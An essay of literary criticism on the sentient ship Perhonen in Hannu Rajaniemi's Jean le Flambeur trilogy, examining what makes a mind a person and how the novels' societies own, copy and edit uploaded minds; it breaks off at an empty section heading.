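# Perhonen and machine personhood in Hannu Rajaniemi's Jean le Flambeur trilogy

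## The three novels and the kinds of mind in them

Perhonen is a talking spaceship in Hannu Rajaniemi's Jean le Flambeur trilogy of science fiction novels: *The Quantum Thief* (2010), *The Fractal Prince* (2012) and *The Causal Angel* (2014). The books are set centuries from now, in a solar system where most artificial minds are copies of human minds that others have put to work.

The ship Perhonen has one pilot, Mieli, who is also her friend. *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Hannu Rajaniemi* (Wolfe, 2012) describes the ship as having a rather sardonic AI "owned" by Mieli. The trilogy is full of minds in a similar position, able to talk and plan while others copy or wipe them. Which of these minds do the books treat as persons, and on what grounds?

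### The story in outline

*The Quantum Thief* opens in the Dilemma Prison, a simulated jail inside a ring almost a thousand kilometres across, near the orbit of Neptune. In Reactor's *The Quantum Thief (Excerpt)* (2011), the authorised text of the first chapter, millions of copies of the thief Jean le Flambeur are serving time there. Mieli commits a crime so that the jailers will imprison her too, breaks one copy out and wakes him in a new body aboard Perhonen. She takes her orders from the pellegrini, a copy of Joséphine Pellegrini, who is one of the rulers of the Sobornost, the collective of uploaded minds that controls the inner solar system. The pellegrini wants something stolen, Mieli wants her lost lover Sydän back, and Jean wants his memories, which he hid on Mars before his arrest. According to a review in Strange Horizons, an online magazine, Mieli's and Jean's wishes hold the first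 book together.

On Mars Jean recovers only part of his past, and the three go on to Earth. Kirkus Reviews' *THE FRACTAL PRINCE* describes the job there as looting the mind of Matjek Chen, another Sobornost ruler, while Strange Horizons says it is stealing the first copy made of him. That copy is a four-year-old boy. The theft ends with Chen's Dragons, minds built only as weapons, devouring the Earth. When a Sobornost hunter attacks the ship, Perhonen shoots Mieli into space to save her and does not survive.

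The third book begins with Jean in flight with the boy Matjek, aboard a vessel the size of a cherry. In *The Causal Angel (Excerpt)* (Rajaniemi, 2014), Perhonen has made Jean promise to look after Mieli. A ship of the zoku, the Sobornost's great rivals, has picked her up and is carrying her to Saturn. Jean sets out after her while the Sobornost's rulers turn on each other and the solar system slides into war. According to Gwern's *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, the old universe comes apart at the end, and each surviving party gets a new one that suits it.

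### Uploading, and the word "gogol"

Uploading someone means recording their brain's workings closely enough to run the mind as software. The books describe more than one way to do this, some of them brutal. Tuulik (2016), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, translates a chapter of the first novel in which a masked vigilante explains how a Martian chocolate maker died. His killers infected him with a virus that made his neurons sensitive to yellow light. They ran light cables through small holes in his skull, stimulated his brain with lasers for hours and recorded the firing patterns. They then worked out a "black box" function, a program that reproduces those patterns without anyone having to understand how the neurons produced them. The vigilante calls the method crude and ancient, something people once tried on rats. Jean was uploaded differently, and remembers the adult Chen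 taking his brain apart neuron by neuron. The boy Matjek had an easier time. He remembers being ill, then a bed in a white room, then a beach where he felt fine again.

Once a mind is software, whoever holds the file can copy, edit or delete it like any other file. The Dilemma Prison shows most of these possibilities in a few pages. Each prisoner sits in a cell on a grid and plays the prisoner's dilemma against the neighbours. In this standard problem from game theory, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other. In the prison, cooperating means holding fire and defecting means shooting. The best result for a player is to shoot someone who holds fire, and the next best is for both to hold fire. It is bad for both if both shoot, and worst for a player to hold fire while the other shoots. In a single game, each player does better by shooting, whatever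 the other does, even though both would be better off if both held fire. Repeating the game changes this, because a player can punish a betrayal in a later round.

The jailers, immortal minds called the Archons, add two rules. A prisoner who outscores his neighbours at the end of a round receives duplicates of himself, which replace and erase the losers. And each time a prisoner comes back from being shot, the Archons alter his neural makeup slightly, on the theory that selection will eventually produce someone who cooperates. Copying, deleting and editing minds is routine in the prison, and Jean remains replaceable after he leaves. When he plays coy with Mieli about the theft, she tells the ship to throw him out and says she will go back for another copy of him.

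Software can also run at different speeds. In *The Causal Angel*, Jean needs to talk to a friend on Mars, several light-minutes away, so he slows his clock until the gaps between messages feel like the pauses in an ordinary conversation. Perhonen remembers a past war with pleasure partly because it let her think so fast.

Merging is harder to picture. The closest example in the first chapter is the pellegrini, who travels hidden inside Mieli's head and complains that there is not enough room. When Mieli comes back from the prison unsure whether she is still herself, the pellegrini touches her cheek and the doubt disappears. She advises Mieli to stop worrying about who is who and realise "that they are all you." Rajaniemi discusses the idea behind such scenes in *Consciousness loops can actually inhabit another person's consciousness*, an EU-China International Literary Festival interview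 about how strange loops influenced his fiction. A strange loop is a pattern that refers back to itself, and some philosophers think a self is one. If so, a second brain might also be able to run the pattern.

The books call a human mind copied into software a gogol. Glenn (2022), in *HADRON AGE SF (37)*, traces the word to Nikolai Gogol's *Dead Souls*, as other readers do. Russian landowners counted their serfs as "souls", and Gogol's hero buys dead serfs who are still listed on the tax rolls. A gogol is similarly a soul that remains somebody's asset after the body is gone. One person's gogols form a copyclan, and copies of a ruler carry the ruler's name in lower case, so Joséphine Pellegrini heads a clan of pellegrinis.

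### The powers and peoples

Seven of these rulers, the Founders, govern the Sobornost. They were once human, and Jean used to go drinking with them. Now their faces are on every Sobornost ship and building, and he calls them god-kings with a trillion subjects. Their technology runs on gogols, which are copies of people, and according to Glenn they mean to upload every sentient mind in the solar system. Gwern argues that superintelligences designed from scratch turn into Dragons, which nobody can safely use, so every faction keeps to human-like minds and ordinary software instead.

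The zoku descend from clans of online gamers, and they reject copying altogether. Their members wear jewels that hold quantum states, and an unknown quantum state cannot be duplicated. Quantum mechanics is linear, so a device given a combination of two states must return the same combination of the outputs it gives for each state alone. Suppose a copier turns state *a* into the pair *aa* and state *b* into *bb*. Given *a* + *b*, it must then produce *aa* + *bb*, but a true copy would be (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b*), which also contains *ab* and *ba*. The first book owes its title to this theorem. In Tachyon Publications' *Locus interviews Hannu Rajaniemi*, the author recalls wondering what a gentleman thief could still steal in a society without scarcity, and settling on quantum information because nobody can copy it.

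On Gwern's reading, the zoku consider a person to be whoever holds a particular set of such states. That protects them from the Sobornost's kind of slavery, in which a mind belongs forever to whoever runs it, but Gwern thinks the jewels also slowly brainwash the wearer into an appendage of the clan. Jean relies on something like this in *The Causal Angel* when he rigs one zoku's traffic market so that its members, whose jewels oblige them to follow the collective will, send the ship carrying Mieli down a slower route.

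On Mars, the walking city of the Oubliette uses time as money. Citizens spend their allotted lifetimes, and those who run out serve a term as the Quiet, minds in working machines, before they get a human body back. A privacy system called gevulot guards citizens against mind thieves and lets each of them decide what others may see or remember of them. In the desert city of Sirr on Earth, people live alongside jinni, uploaded minds without bodies. Mieli's people, the Oortians, are descendants of Finns who settled the Oort cloud, the shell of comets at the edge of the solar system. They dislike tampering with minds. The Sobornost machinery in Mieli's head could find a painful feeling and put it away, but she declines to use it because an Oortian warrior would not.

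### Three senses of "person"

"Person" can mean three things in the trilogy, and a mind can be a person in one sense but not another. In the first sense, a person is any mind with a point of view and wants of its own. In the second, a person is someone whom others treat as a person, by talking to her, making promises to her and missing her when she is gone. In the third, a person is someone whom law or custom protects from being owned, copied, edited or deleted.

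The boy Matjek shows that a mind can have a point of view, and be treated as someone, without any protection in law. His parents took him to an upload insurance company when he was four. The copy has spent the centuries since on an endless afternoon at the beach in a private virtual world, while the original grew up to become the Founder Chen. Aboard Jean's little ship, the boy reads the Narnia books, objects to the way they end, wants to help with the rescue and asks whether he and Jean are both dead. He clearly has a point of view. Jean sometimes finds him tiresome but treats him as someone, explaining things to him, offering a sort of apology and taking his hand. Yet when the conversation becomes awkward, Jean considers restoring a version of Matjek from a few days earlier, who would remember neither the conversation nor Jean. He could do it at once, and no law or person would stop him.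 The boy's safety depends entirely on Jean, who decides against it because "there are lines that have to be drawn."

Jean was once on the other end of the same arrangement. Mieli bargains with him and loses her temper with him, as she would with a person rather than a tool, but she also tells him that his body and mind are on loan. A character can also treat something as a person without any evidence that it is one. In the prison, Jean makes small talk with a warmind, a many-eyed thing in the next cell, before every exchange of shots, although he does not know whether it can hear him.

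In these novels, a mind that is protected against copying may still be open to other kinds of tampering. Citizens of the Oubliette have elaborate defences against copying, but, as Tuulik recounts, they learn at the end of the first book that hidden rulers have filled their memories with a war of independence that never happened. The zoku cannot be copied but, if Gwern is right, their own jewels edit what they want. Because we can infer little about one protection from another, it is worth asking which ones each kind of mind has.

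### Whose word the reader has

Much of what readers know about these minds comes through Jean. Tuulik notes that *The Quantum Thief* follows three characters, Jean, Mieli and the young Martian detective Isidore Beautrelet, and that only Jean narrates in the first person. Glenn adds that some of Jean's scenes, where he uses another name or a disguise, are in the third person too. The ship, Perhonen, is not one of the three, so readers of the first book see her from outside, through people who like her or want something from her.

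Jean is also a poor witness. He lies for a living, large parts of his memory are missing, and in the third book he calls himself an edited gogol. When Perhonen tells him at their first meeting that Mieli is not exactly her boss, he guesses at a romance between a human and a gogol. She corrects him about the romance but doesn't say whether she is a gogol, so a careless reader could easily mistake his guess for fact. The same chapter also shows Mieli and Perhonen talking without Jean, in third-person narration that stays close to Mieli. Scenes like this help us check his account. By the start of *The Causal Angel* the ship is gone, so this check is no longer available, and we learn of Perhonen's last request from a line in Jean's memory.

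Rajaniemi explains very little, so readers rely on one another to understand the books. Tuulik finds the first four chapters difficult for newcomers and old fans alike, and reports that some readers wrote a glossary for Wikipedia because the book had none. After Wikipedia deleted it, a fan page, *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince / Jean le Flambeur*, replaced it. Gwern finished the trilogy too confused to review it properly and understood it only when he reread it years later.

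Some of the resulting errors matter more than others. A column in Strange Horizons tentatively suggests that gogols are "clones and/or avatars", perhaps partial ones, of humans or other beings. But a gogol is a whole mind, while an avatar is controlled by someone else, so the two would have very different claims to being persons. SF Encyclopedia's *Rajaniemi, Hannu*, a generally good short account, describes the solar system as "governed by AIs", which hides the fact that its cruellest masters began as human beings. The entry also calls the hero Jean de Flambeur. The novels are a better authority on these points than any summary, including the publisher's. The blurb above the opening chapter of *The Causal Angel* misspells Mieli as "Miele" and Perhonen as "Perhonnen".

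## What Perhonen says and does, and her bond with Mieli

### The ship

*The Quantum Thief* (Rajaniemi, 2010) describes Perhonen as an Oortian spidership, made of separate modules joined by nanofibre tethers. The modules can move along the tethers like spiders in a web, and the living quarters spin around a central axis to give the crew something like gravity. Her sails extend several kilometres around the hull in concentric rings as thin as soap bubbles. They catch sunlight and the beams that push traffic around the solar system. Light carries momentum, so it pushes very slightly on whatever reflects it. Near Neptune, where the story opens, sunlight is about nine hundred times weaker than at Earth, and it would push on ten square kilometres of perfect mirror with a force of about a tenth of a newton, the weight of two sheets of paper.

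Jean wakes in the ship's small interior, a cylinder about ten metres long and five across. Its transparent walls are the colour of dirty comet ice, with rune-like carvings suspended in them. Round bonsai trees float down the middle. White butterflies fly everywhere. They are Perhonen's avatars, little bodies through which she can be present in the room. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki of storytelling devices, their wings make up a flickering human face. Perhonen's voice is warm and female, and to Jean it sounds like a younger version of Mieli's.

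"Perhonen" is Finnish for a butterfly or moth. The ship's pilot, Mieli, has a name that means "mind", and Sydän, the woman she is searching for, has one that means "heart". Mieli also has a silver butterfly tattooed on her chest. In the dream that keeps her sane in prison, Sydän traces its lines with a finger, and Mieli suddenly feels cold and tells her to stop, for reasons the chapter doesn't explain.

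### Mieli comes back

Perhonen waits for months among the asteroids that share Neptune's orbit, keeping the body that Mieli will return to. When Mieli returns, Perhonen first reports that she has put the thief away. Mieli takes one of the butterflies into her palm, and Perhonen teases her by asking whether she is feeling amorous. Mieli answers that she just missed her. Perhonen says she missed Mieli too, and that it was terrible to wait all alone.

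The teasing is weak evidence that Perhonen has feelings, since a designer could easily give a ship's computer a playful manner. The loneliness is better evidence, because she mentions the long wait again later to Jean, when Mieli isn't there to be flattered by it. Her consistency doesn't prove that she suffered, since she could be acting, but she has no obvious reason to keep up the act in front of a stranger.

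Perhonen then speaks more boldly. Seeing that Mieli is unwell, she says that she should not have let Mieli go. She evidently thinks that the decision was partly hers, and she blames herself for not objecting or refusing to help. She also blames the pellegrini for making Mieli go. Mieli hushes her, afraid that the pellegrini will hear, but the pellegrini does hear. She calls Perhonen "little ship" and tells her that she always takes care of her children.

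Perhonen says nothing more while the pellegrini is there. The pellegrini is condescending, but she does answer the ship, and she is just as condescending to Mieli, whom she calls a naughty girl a moment later. She then reaches into Mieli's mind and removes the distress that Perhonen had noticed. Habib and Tahir (2025), in *Posthuman Identity and Gender in Hannu Rajaniemi's The Quantum Thief*, argue that the pellegrini presents this repair as a gift while denying Mieli any say in her recovery. They find Mieli's resistance in private doubts, suppressed memories and occasional acts of rebellion. Their article mentions "Mieli's ship" only as the place where Jean feels like a stranger in his new body. Perhonen's complaint would help their case, because the ship says aloud what Mieli will not. When the pellegrini asks Mieli what she thinks of Jean, Mieli replies that it is not her place to say.

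Perhonen and the pellegrini also disagree about how to look after Mieli. The pellegrini thinks Mieli is damaged and can be adjusted, while Perhonen thinks someone has hurt her, and apologises for her own part in it.

### Talking to the thief

Perhonen speaks to Jean while he is alone in his cabin. She asks whether he is glad to be out. When he remarks that her captain seems on edge, she tells him that she is keeping an eye on him and that he doesn't know what Mieli went through to free him. He points out that her boss may not want her chatting with a master criminal. She replies that she thinks she can handle him, and that Mieli is not exactly her boss.

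Much of the conversation that follows is flirtation. Perhonen calls one of Jean's old thefts classy. He says she doesn't look a day over three hundred, and she asks if he really thinks so. She is offended when he studies his own new body instead of paying attention to her. Jean wonders whether her accent is real, and the flirtation may also be an act, since she is watching a dangerous man and has good reason to get him talking.

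The clearest sign in the chapter that Perhonen has a will of her own is that she talks to Jean because she wants company, though she knows, or at least suspects, that Mieli would object. When she offers to show him around, she says that Mieli won't mind because she is busy. But a page later, after he has dodged a question about why he was in prison, Perhonen sighs that perhaps she shouldn't be talking to him, since Mieli would not like it if she knew. She explains that they haven't had anyone interesting on board for a long time. Her warning to Jean and her complaint about the pellegrini could both come from a built-in instinct to protect the pilot, but gossiping with a thief does nothing for Mieli's safety.

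Her taste for war doesn't come from that instinct either. When Jean compares crime to war, she tells him excitedly that war was much better. She and Mieli fought in the Protocol War between the Sobornost and the zoku, and stole Metis, one of Jupiter's small inner moons, by knocking it out of orbit with a bomb. She says she loved it because "you get to think so fast." That is an alarming thing to enjoy. It is also the only time in the chapter that she describes what being Perhonen is like, and otherwise readers have to infer her inner life from her behaviour.

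We don't learn how far Perhonen would go in resisting a direct order. Mieli says "please" when she tells Perhonen to throw Jean off the ship, and Jean gives in before Perhonen obeys or argues.

### Where her mind came from

Perhonen tells Jean that Mieli made her, then corrects herself: "Well, not me, but the ship." She adds that she is older than she looks and that she heard about him before the Collapse, the catastrophe that ruined the old Earth. Mieli strikes Jean as genuinely young. If Perhonen's memories are real, her mind is much older than Mieli and must have come from somewhere else.

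Readers of the whole trilogy give two accounts of where Perhonen's mind came from. Some say that Mieli sang her from the alinen, the realm where Oortians go when they die. According to TV Tropes, she is a gogol, made from the uploaded mind of an ancient Oortian whom Mieli recalled from the alinen. These accounts can both be true. The Oortians build their ships by hand in religious rites, so singing may be their way of engineering a ship's mind. And if the alinen holds the dead, whoever Mieli called out of it had presumably once been alive.

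The opening chapter is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it. Perhonen's remark distinguishes her mind from her hull, as we would expect if Mieli had built a ship and then invited someone into it, and her memory of Jean's early fame suggests she had a life before this one. Gwern's argument that every faction keeps to human-like minds also supports the account. But TV Tropes also lists artificial intelligences among the things Oortians make by hand, and in a world where rulers can invent a city's past, a ship's memories could be invented too. Still, no one in the story has an obvious motive for giving a ship false memories of a thief's early career. Perhonen was most likely once a human being.

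If so, "machine personhood" only partly fits her. She has a machine's body, with sails and butterflies instead of limbs, and someone can presumably copy or edit her like any other software. But her mind would be no more artificial than Jean's. We could then learn from her case whether other people still treat a human mind as someone after it has died and come back as a vehicle, but little about whether a mind designed from scratch could be a person.

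### "She", "it" and "my ship"

Mieli introduces the ship to Jean with the words "she is my ship". This settles little about whether Perhonen is a person, because English speakers have long called ships "she" without thinking of them as people, and "my" can refer to a sister or a car. Mieli's next sentence is more informative. She tells Jean that as long as he is aboard, "we are your gods." Jean takes "we" to mean two gods and asks if they are Kuutar and Ilmatar, the Oortian spirits of the moon and the air.

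The narration is less consistent in its pronouns for Perhonen. In the scene told from Mieli's side, Perhonen is "the ship" and her voice is "its warm voice", even while she and Mieli are saying how much they missed each other. In the same passage, Mieli reflects that this voice, at least, belongs to her. Jean's narration calls Perhonen "it" when describing her modules, which is natural enough, but switches between "she" and "it" when she is talking. It uses "she" when Perhonen recalls the war "excitedly", but when she falls silent a few lines later, Jean wonders whether "it" has realised that it said too much. She has actually stopped talking because she has spotted the Archons' warships.

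The choice between "she" and "it" for Perhonen doesn't consistently signal affection or distance. In *The Causal Angel*, Jean still writes "it" when he is missing her badly. Rajaniemi's first language, Finnish, may have something to do with this, although that is only a guess. Finnish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", and in everyday speech Finns often refer to people with the word for "it". Jean also says in one sentence that "it" realised something, so for him the pronoun does not rule out a mind.

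The publisher's descriptions are no more consistent. The blurb for *The Fractal Prince* calls Mieli the "owner of the ship", while the blurb for *The Causal Angel* calls the ship "independently minded". Both could be right, since a mind can have both opinions and an owner, as most of the gogols in these books probably do. The opening chapter mentions no law or custom that would protect Perhonen if someone else owned her. The pellegrini rearranges Mieli's feelings without asking, and nothing suggests that she would hesitate to do the same to the ship's. Perhonen's safety depends on Mieli's friendship and on the pellegrini finding them both useful.

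### The second book and her death

*The Fractal Prince* begins with Jean trying to break into a locked box while a Hunter, a Sobornost weapon, comes after him. The blurb describes Perhonen as "being eaten alive", a phrase that fits an animal better than a vehicle. Jean's schemes endanger Mieli and Perhonen so often that Mieli's loyalty to the pellegrini begins to strain. Jean also uses Perhonen as hardware, running a virtual world on her that becomes the trap in which he catches a copy of one of the Founders.

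Near the end, with Earth already falling to the Dragons, a Hunter attacks again. At the opening of the third novel, Jean recalls that Perhonen tried to save Mieli from the Hunter by shooting her into space. TV Tropes says instead that Perhonen sacrifices herself to save both Jean and Mieli from Chen and the Dragons, but the novel is the better authority. The Aun, powerful beings descended from the boy Matjek's imaginary friends, claim to have rescued Jean from the rogue nanotechnology in Earth's atmosphere. Jean adds bitterly that they did not save Perhonen.

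He later sees a recording of the moment. Someone has falsified the public records of Earth's last days, so he turns to the Oubliette. Its Quiet have planted light-sensitive flowers across Mars that together work as a telescope. In the flowers' images he finds Perhonen's winged web. There is a flash, a smaller shape flies out of it, and he watches Mieli tumble through space until the zoku pick her up.

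As Perhonen is dying in the second book, she throws Mieli clear. That alone would be weak evidence that she is more than a well-designed vehicle, since an ejection seat does the same for a pilot. But she also asks Jean to look after Mieli, adds "for me", and makes him promise. She is thinking about a time when she will not be there, and she appeals to his regard for her. She has also judged him correctly, after warning him at their first meeting that she was watching him. She was sorry in the first book that she had let Mieli go into danger, and this time she makes sure that someone will follow Mieli.

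The decision creates dangers she may not have foreseen, and Jean remarks drily that it must have seemed like a good idea at the time. Mieli served the Sobornost for twenty years and carries a copy of a Founder in her head, so several powers want to capture her and open her mind.

### The promise and the mourning

In Publishers Weekly's review of *The Causal Angel*, Jean's plan to rescue Mieli is the starting point of the plot. His promise is a large part of why he does it, but not the only reason. The young detective Isidore, now the ruler of the Oubliette, asks Jean what he owes Mieli, since he is free to go wherever he likes. Jean thinks of the little that survived his imprisonment and asks himself what he has left except promises. He also thinks that Mieli still has a chance of a better life, and that the pellegrini has ruined enough people. But he tells Isidore only that it is the kind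 of thing Jean le Flambeur would do.

Nobody could make Jean keep his promise to Perhonen, since Perhonen is dead and Mieli is far away on a zoku ship. Jean is a habitual liar, but he feels bound by this promise, as people do when they think they owed something to the person who died.

While searching for Mieli, he wishes for the gogols that Perhonen ran to gather intelligence, then admits he misses the ship herself more. When the boy Matjek upsets him with questions about death, he thinks she would have known exactly what to say. He also remembers her asking what he would do once their mission was over, a question that still frightens him. Isidore, who calls her only Mieli's ship, is also grateful to her because she once saved his city from the phoboi, the creatures that plague it.

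Mieli hasn't begun to grieve, because she hasn't heard the news yet. Jean expects that there will be blood when she does, "mostly mine". He clearly thinks it will be more to her than the loss of a vehicle.

Jean's mourning is striking in a world with so many ways around death. According to TV Tropes, the zoku think so little of losing a body that they mark it with a party, and the Sobornost keep so many copies of everyone that they count a death as some lost information. Yet Jean doesn't look for another copy of Perhonen or talk of restoring her from a backup. There may not be one. The books seem to have only one Perhonen, though they have many copies of Jean. The wiki's account of the ending doesn't mention her return either. In that account, Mieli carries the zoku of Saturn into another universe, and in the last scene someone breaks yet another copy of Jean out of prison.

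### A stock character?

A sceptic could say that all this reads too much into a familiar type. Science fiction has had talking ships with feelings since at least Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang* (1969), whose heroine is a human brain in a starship's hull. Even the publisher seems to have been a little embarrassed. A letter quoted in Strange Horizons introduces Mieli and her "intelligent (and really rather jealous) ship", then adds "So far so-so." Perhonen flirts with Jean within minutes of his waking up. Nearly everything she wants concerns Mieli, and she has no quest of her own, while Jean seeks his memories and Mieli her lost lover. Her death then gives the hero a reason to rescue the heroine.

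This is mostly fair as a description of her job in the plot. The jealousy is harder to find, at least in the first chapter, where she laughs off the idea of a romance with Mieli and the closest she comes to jealousy is the joke about feeling amorous. Her own tastes, for fast thinking, clever thefts and interesting visitors, are slight, but at least one of them leads her to go behind Mieli's back.

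Readers have liked Perhonen more than the size of her part would suggest. Okazu's *Summer Reading* (2017) considers Mieli as important to the plot as Jean, but might put Perhonen slightly higher in the cast list. One reader of *The Fractal Prince* found the other characters unengaging and rooted only for the ship. Kara.Reviews' *The Quantum Thief* finds Mieli "mostly a cipher". Perhonen helps with this problem, because her worry and teasing show a side of Mieli that she hides behind her sternness with everyone else. However, a reviewer in Strange Horizons credits the first book's "sympathetic human characters", meaning Jean and Mieli, and mentions Perhonen only as Mieli's ship. A lovable sidekick is also a stock type, so readers' affection for Perhonen doesn't answer the sceptic.

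Perhonen's supporting role in the plot does not show that she lacks a will, since someone can have a will and still live mainly for another person. Mieli tells the pellegrini "I live to serve", and has given two decades to recovering Sydän. There is evidence that the pellegrini manufactured Mieli for the purpose. Few readers conclude that Mieli is a piece of equipment, and Perhonen, who criticises the pellegrini aloud until Mieli hushes her, has at least as good a claim to a mind of her own.

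## How the societies of the books treat copied minds

Having a mind of her own would not protect Perhonen in most of the solar system. Nearly every society in the trilogy lives alongside copied minds, and each has its own rules about who may own, copy, edit or erase them.

### The Sobornost

The Sobornost permits almost any treatment of copied minds. According to TV Tropes, it splices the gogols that run its machinery and cuts them down to fit the job. *A Puzzle Box of a Quest Fantasy* (Goldschlager, 2012) quotes a battle scene in which a Sobornost commander sees through the eyes of all his "copybrothers", including the minds inside the smallest missiles. Those minds presumably die when the missiles hit. They and the commander are copies of the Founder Sumanguru, who, according to his own legend, escaped from an upload camp at the age of eleven and later wiped out the gogol trade in Central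 Africa.

As Goldschlager explains, the members of a copyclan branch off at different times, and each carries as many of the important memories as its task requires. TV Tropes reports that the Founders have also edited feelings, programming every uploaded mind, including later copies of themselves, to feel religious awe towards them. So when a gogol serves willingly, we learn very little about what it would have wanted without this editing.

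The Sobornost justifies all this with the Great Common Task, its plan to upload everyone and rewrite the laws of physics so that nobody has to die. The name comes from Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian philosopher who taught that humanity's common task was to raise the dead. The Founders seem to believe in this goal. The hsien-kus, copies of a pair of scholarly twins, are building a machine that would take the Earth apart molecule by molecule to keep a perfect record of it.

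The pellegrini tells Mieli that all her copies are her, which gives the Founders another defence. If she is right, deleting one copy loses very little, because the person carries on elsewhere. But forced labour would still be wrong, because each copy feels its own pain. In the first chapter of *The Quantum Thief*, which Reactor published, Jean is one of millions of copies, but he still suffers when he is shot. A single opponent has shot him fourteen thousand times, and he says you never get used to the feeling.

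In *Posthuman Identity and Memory in Hannu Rajaniemi's The Quantum Thief*, Lehto (2024) observes that uploading has overcome many of the body's weaknesses but has increased inequality and turned minds into commodities. Lehto also argues that people in the novel remain human inside after they leave their bodies, which would mean that the Sobornost's machinery consists largely of people.

### Does only the original count?

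TV Tropes also claims that only the original counts as a person and that everyone regards later copies as unimportant slaves. The fan blog Lewyland (2015) makes a similar distinction, using "gogol" for any digital human who is not the "Prime" or the only one of their kind.

The opening chapters of the first and third novels contain no such rule, and some events in them seem to conflict with it. Mieli picks one Jean out of millions without asking which came first. The pellegrini who gives her orders is also a copy, and Jean calls her a "Founder gogol", but nobody treats her as unimportant. TV Tropes itself says that the most cooperative inmates of the Dilemma Prison will eventually leave as upstanding citizens of the Sobornost. By then they will be copies of copies, with thousands of random edits.

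A mind's rank explains its treatment better than whether it is an original or a copy. A Founder's copies give orders to everyone else's copies, and a Founder's higher copies give orders to the lower ones, down to the missile. The fans' rule may describe how the Sobornost treats ordinary people's gogols, but it doesn't hold for copies in general.

### The Quiet

Gogols horrify the people of the Oubliette. In one of the two chapters that Tuulik translates, the detective Isidore can't keep the distaste out of his voice when he says the word, which to him means a mind "enslaved to carry out tasks". That phrase also fairly describes the Quiet, who carry the city on their backs, do its paperwork and fight off the phoboi. Unlike gogols, the Quiet serve for a limited time, and then the Resurrection Men, who look after the city's dead, return them to human bodies.

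In Strange Horizons (2010), the critic John Clute compares the arrangement to Thomas M. Disch's "Pyramids for Minnesota" (1974), a proposal that every adult spend one year in slavery for every four years of freedom, to keep the world running. Clute stresses that the bondage in the Oubliette is also temporary.

The fixed term and the return are points in favor of Quiet service. Somebody has to hold the city up, and since everyone serves, the people who benefit from the work also do it, as with conscription. Marc Deveraux, the chocolate maker whose murder Isidore investigates, is in his third life as a citizen, so he has presumably been a Quiet twice. Until his murder he had a wife, a daughter and a famous shop.

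Disch's proposal gives everyone the same ratio of freedom to service. In the Oubliette, where time is the currency, the rich can put off becoming Quiet, while the poor become Quiet sooner. Isidore pays a hundred kiloseconds for a cab to a party, which is nearly twenty-eight hours of his life as a citizen. Deveraux's assistant, Siv Lindström, spent almost a century as a Quiet. Under Disch's scheme, someone who served that long would also have had nearly four centuries of freedom.

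The service also changed her. She remembers being "yourself, but not yourself", because the part of her that speaks was busy with machine things. After a while this seemed right, but she still felt wrong when it was over. Isidore says some people come back wanting to be machines again.

The sharpest complaint comes from Deveraux's teenage daughter, Élodie, who says it is unfair to make her generation Quiet when they neither ruined the old Kingdom of Mars nor created the phoboi. Her complaint is easy to ignore because she makes it while confessing to her part in her father's murder, and Isidore doesn't answer it. Her punishment will probably be an early term as a Quiet. Because the city also uses Quiet service as a punishment, it is hard to see it as a shared civic duty.

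According to TV Tropes, the Oubliette began as a penal colony for terraforming Mars, and its secret rulers, the cryptarchs, alter the memories of everyone who becomes Quiet. At least one citizen, Xuexue, arrived as a prisoner gogol. Lindström, who made a chocolate dress with Deveraux, fondly recalls wearing one like it in the Kingdom. But the Kingdom is part of the Oubliette's forged history, so someone probably gave her that memory while she was Quiet.

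A fixed term of service with a guaranteed return could be a just way to share unpleasant work, if the people doing it knew the truth and had some say in the conditions. The Oubliette's citizens lack both that knowledge and that say, partly because the cryptarchs use the service to deceive them.

### Stolen minds

Gogol pirates steal citizens' minds for the Sobornost. They usually befriend a victim and collect pieces of his gevulot until they have enough to break in by brute force. They wanted Deveraux because the Sobornost is obsessed with the human senses, especially taste and smell. Their agent Sebastian, a copy of the Founder Vasilev, was the boyfriend of Deveraux's daughter Élodie and persuaded her to hand over her father's privacy keys.

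When the keys didn't work, Élodie recorded her father's brain with lasers instead. The fans' *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince / Jean le Flambeur* says gevulot blocks this method, but in the novel the vigilante investigating the case says the method gets around gevulot. Élodie then melted down the chocolate dress and made a new one, with her father's mind encoded in its crystals. Cocoa butter can set in several crystal forms, and Lindström can tell from the texture that the new dress has too much type IV, where the original had type V. Sebastian planned to buy the dress and ship it to the Sobornost.

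Élodie's excuse is that "no one lost anything", since the Resurrection Men would bring her father back. They restore minds from the exomemory, the city's shared store of memories, into newly printed bodies. The Oubliette therefore depends on copying minds too, so its people can hardly object to copying in itself. Their complaint must be about who holds the copy and what they do with it. Even if the plan had worked, one Deveraux would have been at home making chocolate and another working for the Sobornost, perhaps for ever, and Élodie considers only the first. But the recording scrambles her father's stored memories, and he wakes up screaming.

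Sebastian is both a thief and an edited mind. Isidore says that Sebastian's love for Élodie is somebody else's emotion, which his makers put into him. When the vigilante catches him, Sebastian destroys himself, as all vasilevs do. According to TV Tropes, the cryptarchs allow the theft of some citizens' minds so that the Sobornost won't bother to invade.

### The jinni of Sirr

Many of the jinni in *The Fractal Prince* are left over from the Collapse. People from Sirr hunt for these minds in the desert, and merchants like the wealthy Abu Nuwas sell them to the Sobornost. Others become servants. Tori Truslow, reviewing the book in Strange Horizons, describes jinni trapped in devices that harness their energy. According to TV Tropes, the devices are small computers shaped like jars.

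Sirr's reasons for how it treats copied minds are mostly commercial and political. Under a treaty called the Cry of Wrath Accords, the Sobornost's machines may not harvest minds from the desert. Cassar Gomelez, a member of Sirr's ruling Council, wants to change the treaty to let them in. Jinni rebels respond by attacking the trains that carry captured souls. Some jinni in Sirr are evidently used as equipment, but one, Mr Sen, is a member of the Council.

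People in Sirr seem to find it more respectable to trade in jinni than to love one. Cassar has disowned his daughter Tawaddud for having a jinn, the Axolotl, as a lover. He has some reason to object, because the Axolotl is a murderer and the city's most notorious body thief. Jinni can enter a listener's mind by telling a story, then take over the body. But Cassar applies his insult, "lover of monsters", selectively. He lets Abu Nuwas court Tawaddud in return for a vote on the Council, although Abu Nuwas has a jinn entwined with his own mind and sells other jinni for a living.

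The Axolotl was once a man called Zaybak. He remembers taking a train that smelled of people, fast food and coffee, and after losing his body he built himself a dream of a train to live in. Tawaddud knows him as a person with a past, but she also tells stories from her own life to jinni to get inside their minds and extract information.

After the Earth falls, the people of Sirr are in the same position as the jinni. In *The Causal Angel*, their safety depends on Jean, a professional thief, who carries all of them and the city's gods as compressed minds in blue and silver books. The books whisper to each other at the back of his ship.

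### Two objections to copying

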